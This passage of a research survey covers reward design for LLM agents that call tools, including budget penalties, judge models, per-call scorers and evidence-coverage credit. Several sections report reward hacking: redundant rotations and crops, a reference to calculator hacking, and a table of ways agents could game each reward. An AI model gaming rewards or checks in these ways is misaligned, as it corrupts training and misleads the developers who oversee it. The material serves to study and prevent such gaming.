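The value is 1 for a right answer. A wrong answer gets partial credit of at most 0.30, in proportion to the evidence found. These settings keep the score of every wrong answer below that of every right one. The number g, which sets the penalty for calls, is 1.5 for low effort, 1 when the prompt doesn't mention effort, and about 0.67 for high effort.

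For a right answer with a budget of four, all the evidence found and no repeats, the rewards are:

| Calls | Cost | Reward, low effort | Reward, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

This reward penalizes the agent for excess calls and also gives it a bonus for staying under budget. Near the budget, one more call lowers the reward 2.25 times as much at low effort as at high effort.

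The evidence term keeps a lucky guess from earning more than a right answer that used the full budget. A right answer without any calls has found none of the evidence, so its cost is 0 + 1 = 1 and both answers earn 1.00. Suppose again that guesses are right 60% of the time and four searches always succeed. With a budget of four, searching earns 1.00 and guessing earns 0.60 on average, since a wrong answer without calls earns 0. OTC-GRPO gave searching only 0.50.

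### One agent with two levels of effort

Most recipes in this group produce an agent with one fixed pattern of tool use, so a user who wants fewer calls has to train another agent. CARE-PO puts a tag in the prompt that asks for low or high effort. During training, the software picks the level at random for each rollout, so rollouts at different levels are compared in the same GRPO group, and the agent learns to link the tag to a penalty on calls.

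Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with four tools (web search, page retrieval, Python and file reading) and a limit of 20 calls. The table shows accuracy and the average number of calls on 165 GAIA questions, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Accuracy, 4B | Calls, 4B | Accuracy, 9B | Calls, 9B | Accuracy, 27B | Calls, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5% | 8.27 | 40.2% | 8.26 | 51.3% | 10.66 |
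| OTC-PO | 28.1% | 4.14 | 40.6% | 5.01 | 52.1% | 5.57 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9% | 5.01 | 39.8% | 3.42 | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9% | 7.60 | 43.8% | 4.44 | 54.7% | 6.12 |

In five of the six CARE-PO results, the agent was more accurate than the untrained model and made fewer calls. In the sixth, low effort at 9 billion parameters, accuracy stayed the same and calls fell by 58.6%. High effort always led to more calls than low effort, but it improved accuracy only in the 9-billion-parameter model. At 27 billion, low effort was more accurate.

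None of the comparisons includes an agent trained with an answer-only reward, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from ordinary training on research tasks, which the untrained model didn't get.

Prompting alone did not produce the same savings. When Ye and colleagues gave the untrained 9-billion-parameter model the low-effort tag, it made 1.25 fewer calls and lost 3.2 points of accuracy. Stating a call budget in the prompt lowered accuracy by 4.8 points without reducing calls. They also trained the agent with the same penalty per call at every effort level. High effort still led to more calls than low effort, 4.91 against 4.07, but the gap in accuracy shrank from 4.0 points to 1.4.

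For the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, over half of the reduction in calls came from having fewer rollouts that hit the 20-call limit. These fell from 15.6% of all rollouts to 1.4%, and almost all of them end in a wrong answer. The judge labeled 58% of the removed calls as repeats, 20% as returning nothing new, and 21% as necessary. Removing the evidence term from the penalty raised the average from 3.42 calls to 4.00 without changing accuracy, and all the extra calls were in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer.

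Each avoided call also reduces later reading, because the model rereads its whole context at every turn. At low effort, the 9-billion-parameter agent read 67% less text per question than the untrained model.

### Accuracy lost on shorter questions

Ye and colleagues also tested the agents on four sets of questions that require linking several facts: 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA, Musique and Bamboogle. Neither the 4- nor the 27-billion-parameter agent was significantly less accurate than its untrained version at either effort level. The 9-billion-parameter agent was less accurate after training on all four sets at both levels. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort, compared with 75.8% before training.

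Most of these questions need only two facts, and Ye and colleagues argue that there are few unnecessary calls to remove, so further reductions cut necessary ones. The 9-billion-parameter agent reduced its calls the most. At low effort it made 23% as many calls as its untrained version, compared with 35% for the 27-billion-parameter agent and 48% for the smallest. On Bamboogle, the 9-billion-parameter agent averaged half a call per question.

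At that size, OTC-PO had the better balance of accuracy and calls on all four sets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 70.6% with 2.24 calls. Training with a budget that fits long research tasks can therefore lead an agent to make too few calls on shorter questions. Fixing the budget in advance does not prevent this, since all 300 training tasks came from rollouts with many calls that could be cut.

For every training task, the method also needs a solved rollout and an answer that software can grade, while OTC-PO and LightSearcher need only the answer.

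### OTC-PO's collapse at 27 billion parameters

In the 27-billion-parameter model, tool calls under OTC-PO fell to 0.01 per rollout after step 300. The table gives the accuracy of a version that Ye and colleagues saved before the collapse, but even this version had started to lose accuracy on shorter questions. It answered 66.8% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, compared with about 80% for the untrained model and 81% for CARE-PO, as inferred from the published figures. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, the OTC-PO agent again stopped calling tools and its success rate on the training tasks fell, while the CARE-PO agent settled at about three calls per rollout.

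GRPO cannot learn from a group in which every rollout makes the same number of calls, so CARE-PO has a second protection besides the evidence term. The software adds the original solved rollout to each group of eight as a ninth member and scores it like the others, but never gives it a negative advantage.

In most groups the ninth rollout has no direct effect, because it is long and scores below average. But if the agent's eight rollouts all fail without making any calls, they earn 0 and the ninth, which solves the question using tools, earns more. Its advantage is then about +2.83 and each of the others gets about −0.35, so training reinforces the rollout that uses tools and discourages answering without them. In the last fifth of training, 2.22% of rollouts made no calls at 4 billion parameters, 1.42% at 9 billion and 0.28% at 27 billion.

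OTC-PO collapsed only in the 27-billion-parameter model, but size may not be the reason. Ye and colleagues trained that model with a learning rate (which scales each weight update) about 1.7 times as high as for the two smaller models. CARE-PO remained stable at the same rate, so the comparison between the methods is fair at that size, but it doesn't show whether OTC-PO would also collapse in a large model trained at a lower rate.

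## Rewards that judge each call separately

A reward based on a reference count doesn't measure what each call contributed. Suppose a question has a budget of three calls, and two rollouts both answer it correctly with three searches. In one, each search finds a fact that the answer needs. In the other, the first search finds all the needed facts and the next two only reword the first query. Both rollouts earn the same reward, so GRPO reinforces the two useless searches as strongly as the useful ones. CARE-PO's evidence checklist also doesn't distinguish these rollouts, because it records which facts a rollout found and not which search found them.

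A reliable score for each call would distinguish useful calls from unhelpful ones. Designers have scored calls by asking a language model to rate each one, training a smaller model to do the scoring, comparing rollouts that used the tool with rollouts that didn't, and checking search results against a list of required evidence.

### Need and utility

A call can be necessary without being useful. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026; not the paper by Shi, Peng and colleagues with the same main title) defines the two properties by having a model answer each question twice, once without the tool and once with a compulsory call. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1.

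- **Need:** the model needs the tool if its score without it is below an acceptable level.
- **Utility:** the score with the tool minus the score without it.

A call's utility can't exceed the room for improvement, so if the model scores 0.9 on a question unaided, a call can add at most 0.1. Utility can also be negative.

Wu and colleagues measured both for seven models with a web search tool and a calculator. In one test, the models described 500 entities from real chat logs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, needed help on 350 of them, and searching improved 154 of those descriptions (44%). It already did well on the other 150, and searching made 48 of those worse (32%). Some of each change is due to chance, because an unusually good first score tends to fall on a second attempt and an unusually bad one tends to rise.

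The models then decided for themselves whether to search.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Share searched | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither model based its decision on the question. The last column overstates what better decisions could achieve, because it takes the higher of two noisy scores for each question. GPT-5.5 gained only 0.01 from always searching, so much of its apparent room for improvement may be noise.

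The models also misjudged when they needed to search. When Wu and colleagues asked them whether they could answer without help, GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after answering yes, and Llama's answer had little relation to whether it searched. For most of the open models, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity predicted whether a search was needed more accurately than the model's own answer did. Letting this classifier decide when to search raised Mistral's score on the entity test from 0.70 to 0.79.

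On GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with large numbers, the same method lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. The classifier sent 43% of the problems to the calculator, but a model that can't solve a problem alone may also fail to use the calculator properly. Classifiers trained to predict utility gave only small, inconsistent gains. A call's utility can't be known in advance, because it turns on the quality of the tool's output and on the model's skill in using that output.

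An agent can partly judge whether a call is necessary before making it, and a reward for necessary calls teaches that judgment. But a reward for useful results depends partly on the search engine, so it can penalize a sensible query that happened to return poor passages.

### Searches triggered by irrelevant cues

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an answer-only reward can teach an agent to call a tool for the wrong reason, because the reward also reinforces the needless calls in a successful rollout.

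They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In each run, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions but none of the mathematics problems. The cue was a line that looked like a web index entry, a tag reading "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between special markers. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems, where search doesn't help, and compared the agent's behaviour with and without it.

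| Cue | Test | Search rate, no cue | Search rate, cue | Search rate, cue, after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Web-index line | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| Answer markers | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| Answer markers | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |

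The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index line on GSM8K. The last column comes from agents trained with an added penalty for unnecessary calls.

Cues for Python did not have the same effect. When the mathematics problems carried a cue such as the header of a code notebook, the agent made about as many Python calls on factual questions as agents trained without the cue. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agent had learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the mathematics problems. An agent that has not learned to benefit from a tool does not develop a habit of using it that a cue could trigger.

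When a second experiment swapped the cues, code-like cues on the factual questions raised searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points, so the cue also has to suggest the tool. The cue had to be strongly associated with factual questions as well. For the answer markers, the effect on DeepMath was 11.7 points when 80% of the cued training questions were factual, and it vanished at 70%. These results fit the explanation, but the experiment compares only two tasks, which differ in more than how well the agent learned them.

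### A penalty from a judge model

The remedy is to ask another model about each call. The judge, GPT-5 Nano, sees the question, the name of the tool and what the agent sent to it. It counts a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without the tool. Easy arithmetic and double-checking count as unnecessary. The reward is

reward = answer reward − 0.5 × (number of calls judged unnecessary)

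Necessary calls earn no extra reward, so the agent can't collect reward by making more of them. Needless searches on mathematics problems almost disappeared. With the cue present, accuracy was 1.8 to 10.2 points higher than without the penalty in all six tests. It was also higher than that of an agent trained without any cue in five tests, but 3.8 points lower in the sixth.

Yang and colleagues report results with the penalty only on mathematics, where almost no searches are needed. An agent that had stopped searching would produce the same search rates but do badly on the factual questions. They also don't report how often the judge is right. The experiment was small (1,000 questions, 30 steps and one run per condition), and its planted cues are cleaner than any pattern in ordinary training data.

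The judge's accuracy matters because the penalty is large. In the earlier example, an agent is right 20% of the time from memory and 70% of the time after four searches. If the judge wrongly rejects each search with probability e, the penalties for four searches average 4 × 0.5 × e = 2e. The searches add 0.5 to the expected reward for a correct answer, so answering from memory earns more overall once the judge rejects more than a quarter of the needed searches.

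The judge also isn't given the results or the rest of the rollout, so if a question needs a search and the agent runs the same one six times, it would accept all six copies as necessary. But it would probably have caught GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, since a sum typed into a web browser is easy to recognise from the question and the input alone.

The formula adds all the penalties into one total for the rollout, so a needless search also lowers the credit for a useful search in the same rollout.

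### A trained scorer for each call

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, give each call its own credit to avoid penalizing good calls in rollouts that fail later. In one of their examples, an agent asked to name a nobleman's paternal grandfather sensibly searches for the father and finds him, but then gives the father's name as the answer. A reward based only on the final answer penalizes the search along with the mistake.

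Their scorer is a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained in three steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 answers factual questions with a search tool.
2. The same model rereads each whole rollout and gives every call two marks of 0 or 1. One is for necessity, meaning that the call made real progress. The other is for quality, meaning that the query was clear and well aimed. The label is the product of the two marks, so a call must pass on both.
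3. The scorer learns to predict this label from 10,000 rollouts. During reinforcement learning, it reads the rollout up to the result of a call and returns a number between 0 and 1.

Unlike GPT-5 Nano in the previous method, the scorer receives earlier calls and results, so it can detect repeated calls. On a sample of 100 rollouts, human annotators agreed with 89% of the necessity marks and 89% of the quality marks. If the two kinds of error never coincide, up to 22% of the combined labels could be wrong.

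### Comparing a call with others at the same point

GRPO uses relative scores, so Ma and colleagues first rescaled all the call scores in a group together. Later calls usually score lower because they build on earlier mistakes, so long rollouts lost credit for their length and the agent learned to call less. They then compared each call only with calls at the same position in other rollouts.

Suppose four rollouts each make a first call that scores 0.9. Two stop there, and the other two make a second call, which scores 0.7 in one rollout and 0.5 in the other.

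| Call | Score | Rescaled with all calls | Rescaled with calls at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each first call | 0.9 | +0.65 | 0 |
| Better second call | 0.7 | −0.65 | +1 |
| Worse second call | 0.5 | −1.96 | −1 |

When the software rescales credit for all calls together, both second calls lose credit, and the agent learns not to make a second call. If the software instead compares the second calls with each other, the better one gains credit. In the experiment, switching to this comparison raised the average number of searches per question from 2.36 to 2.72 and accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%.

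Adding the call scores to the answer reward raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points in all eight comparisons, which covered search and mathematics, two model sizes for each, and both PPO and GRPO. Variants of the 3-billion-parameter search agent trained with PPO gave more informative results.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 32.8% | not given |
| Answer, plus quality of each call | 31.1% | 3.96 |
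| Answer, plus necessity of each call | 32.3% | 2.82 |
| Answer, plus both | 34.9% | 2.75 |
| Both, combined into one score per rollout | 33.6% | not given |

Rewarding quality alone works like a bonus for each call, since any well-written query earns something, and the agent searched about four times on every set of questions. Scoring necessity as well prevents this. The method in the last row uses the same scorer but applies its score to the whole rollout, and it loses more than half of the gain.

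The weight on the scores has to stay small. In these PPO runs, a perfect call earned 0.05. At 0.3 per call, four perfect calls would earn 1.2, more than a right answer, and accuracy fell to 30.6%, below the answer-only agent's.

### Inferring a tool's worth from the group

A group of rollouts already contains some evidence about a tool, because some rollouts use it and others don't. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues use this evidence for models that write code to edit images. They can say in advance that a sideways photograph needs rotating, but not whether raising the contrast would help with a particular blurry one. For such optional tools they compute

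worth = accuracy of the rollouts that used an extra tool − accuracy of the rollouts that didn't

The software counts the worth only if it is positive and at most one of the eight rollouts succeeded without the tool. It then adds 0.2 times the worth to the reward of each successful rollout that used the tool. If three of five rollouts succeed with the tool and one of three succeeds without it, the worth is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27 and the added reward is about 0.05.

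This method needs no judge, but eight rollouts give a noisy estimate. Suppose a tool has no effect and every rollout has a 30% chance of success, with four rollouts using the tool and four not. The tool would still appear useful in about a third of groups, and its estimated worth would average 0.12 over all groups instead of zero, because the software discards negative results.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes a correction with the same comparison but without this bias. It is called Decision Contrast:

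correction = [n ÷ (n + η)] × (average reward with the tool − average reward without it)

Here n is the number of rollouts in the smaller of the two sets, and η is a constant that shrinks the correction when that set is small. With η = 1, the correction would be halved if only one of 16 rollouts used the tool. The software adds the correction to the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. Since the correction can be negative, a useless tool gets no credit on average, and a harmful one loses credit.

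Neither comparison is possible when all the rollouts use the tool or none do, and GRPO has the same limitation. Both also assume that the rollouts with and without the tool are otherwise alike. If an agent tends to call a tool when it is stuck, its tool-using rollouts will fail more often and the tool will look worse than it is. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem in SAAS by making half the rollouts answer without search.

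### Rewarding required tools, and the penalties that followed

When a question requires tools, Guo and colleagues score the calls against labels. They divide a total reward of 1 among the required tools and give each tool's share the first time the model uses it correctly. For cropping, the reward depends on how much the selected area overlaps the correct one, and each later crop adds only its improvement over the best crop so far.

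The agents found ways to exploit this. Some tried every rotation in turn, because one of them had to be right. Others kept cropping for tiny improvements after they had the answer, or rotated images that were upright. In one rollout, the agent turned the picture the right way up with its first call, kept rotating it, and got the answer wrong.

Guo and colleagues therefore added three penalties. An agent loses reward if it makes more than one call beyond the number of required tools, if it gets a right answer after a crop that missed the target, or if it rotates or flips an image that needs no tool. They then removed parts of the reward for a 7-billion-parameter model:

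| Training | V* (small details) | MVToolBench (several tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.6 | 18.1 |
| Full reward | 83.7 | 60.1 |
| Without the rewards for tools | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Without the penalties | 71.2 | 55.9 |

Without the penalties, the agent did worse on V* than the model before any training. So scoring each call, even with correct labels, can do more harm than an answer-only reward if further calls aren't penalized.

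### Paying for new evidence

The passage a search returns is the most direct evidence that the call was useful. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues built 14,000 training questions from facts in Wikipedia and recorded which passages support each step. One question asks for the dynasty of the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174. Its three steps are to identify the king, his father and the father's dynasty. A search that finds evidence for two of the three steps brings the coverage to 0.67.

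The reward for each search is the increase in coverage over the highest level so far, so repeating a search gives no reward. Huang and colleagues compared this reward with two others. The first rewards a step only after the agent has found evidence for the steps before it. It gives the same search 0.33 because the evidence about the father was still missing. The second needs no labelled passages and rewards the agent when a retrieved passage first contains the final answer.

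They also varied where the credit goes. In one version, the bonuses raise the reward of the whole rollout. In the other, the software compares searches at the same point in five rollouts and adds the result only to the tokens of the query. If the second search in one rollout finds evidence for a new step and those in the other four find nothing, the successful search gets about +1.8 and the others about −0.45 each, before weighting. A redundant call can thus lose credit without any penalty on calls, but not when all five searches being compared are redundant.

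The table gives the average word overlap with the reference answer on 3,197 test questions, for a 4-billion-parameter model. The answer-only agent scored 51.3.

| What earns credit | Credit to the rollout | Credit to the query | Credit to a random query |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | 52.6 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| New evidence, in order | 52.8 | 53.0 | not tested |
| Passage with the answer | 52.7 | 53.5 | 50.4 |

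For the last column, the software shuffled the credits among searches at the same point in different rollouts. Shuffling removed about two-thirds of the gain from new evidence, and the result for answer matches fell below that of the answer-only agent. So most of the benefit comes from crediting the right search. The gains may be slightly overstated because the same test sets were also used to make development decisions.

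The trained agent found more evidence than the answer-only agent but was not consistently better at using it. On 1,200 separate questions, it found all the evidence for 167, against 142 for the answer-only agent, and none for 551, against 616. It made almost the same number of searches, averaging 2.55 against 2.45. When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, neither answered consistently better.

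### Costs, errors and openings for gaming

| Method | Extra cost | Likely error | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model (Yang and colleagues) | One request to the judge for every call | Rejects needed calls at an unknown rate | Repeat a search that the question needs |
| Trained scorer (Ma and colleagues) | 10,000 labelled rollouts, then 8.8% more time per training step | Learns the labelling model's mistakes | Write convincing reasons before a weak call |
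| Comparison within a group (*Thinking with Programming Vision*) | No extra model for optional tools | Pays for useless tools by chance | Add a trivial edit to an answer it already has |
| Evidence found (*Beyond Outcome Rewards*) | Questions with labelled passages and a fixed set of documents | Ignores the same fact on a different page | Retrieve evidence and never use it |

The last column lists risks that follow from the design of each reward. The published cases of gaming are the repeated rotations and crops, and a milder case, the four searches per question under the reward for quality alone.

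Checking whether the retrieved text contains the answer takes much less work than labelling passages, but the right words may appear in an unrelated passage. An agent could also exploit the check by putting its guess into the query and so retrieving pages that contain it. Labelled passages are harder to exploit, but they tie the method to one collection of documents, which rules out the live web.

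For long web research tasks, designers therefore tend to return to judges. *EG-GRPO* (2026) uses one model, Qwen-Flash, both to grade the final answer and to verify the evidence at each step. This is simple, but a factual error by the judge could distort both rewards in the same direction. *TAPO* argues that scoring every step is expensive and does not guarantee accuracy. Because near-identical queries retrieve the same information, its software can instead compare how the same call fared in successful and failed rollouts.

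*Self-Credit* (2026) replaces the outside judge by having the agent cite the turns that mattered in its own rollouts. Compared with a stronger judge model's choices, these citations had an F1 score of about 70%. This saves the compute of running a separate judge, but because the agent grades itself, training could reward it for citing calls that didn't matter.

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) goes further by not using a reference answer. The software samples many answers to a question, treats them as the possible outcomes, and scores each turn by how it shifts the balance between them. The method suits unlabelled questions. It could fail when most of the sampled answers share the same mistake, because a search that found the correct answer could then look like a step in the wrong direction.
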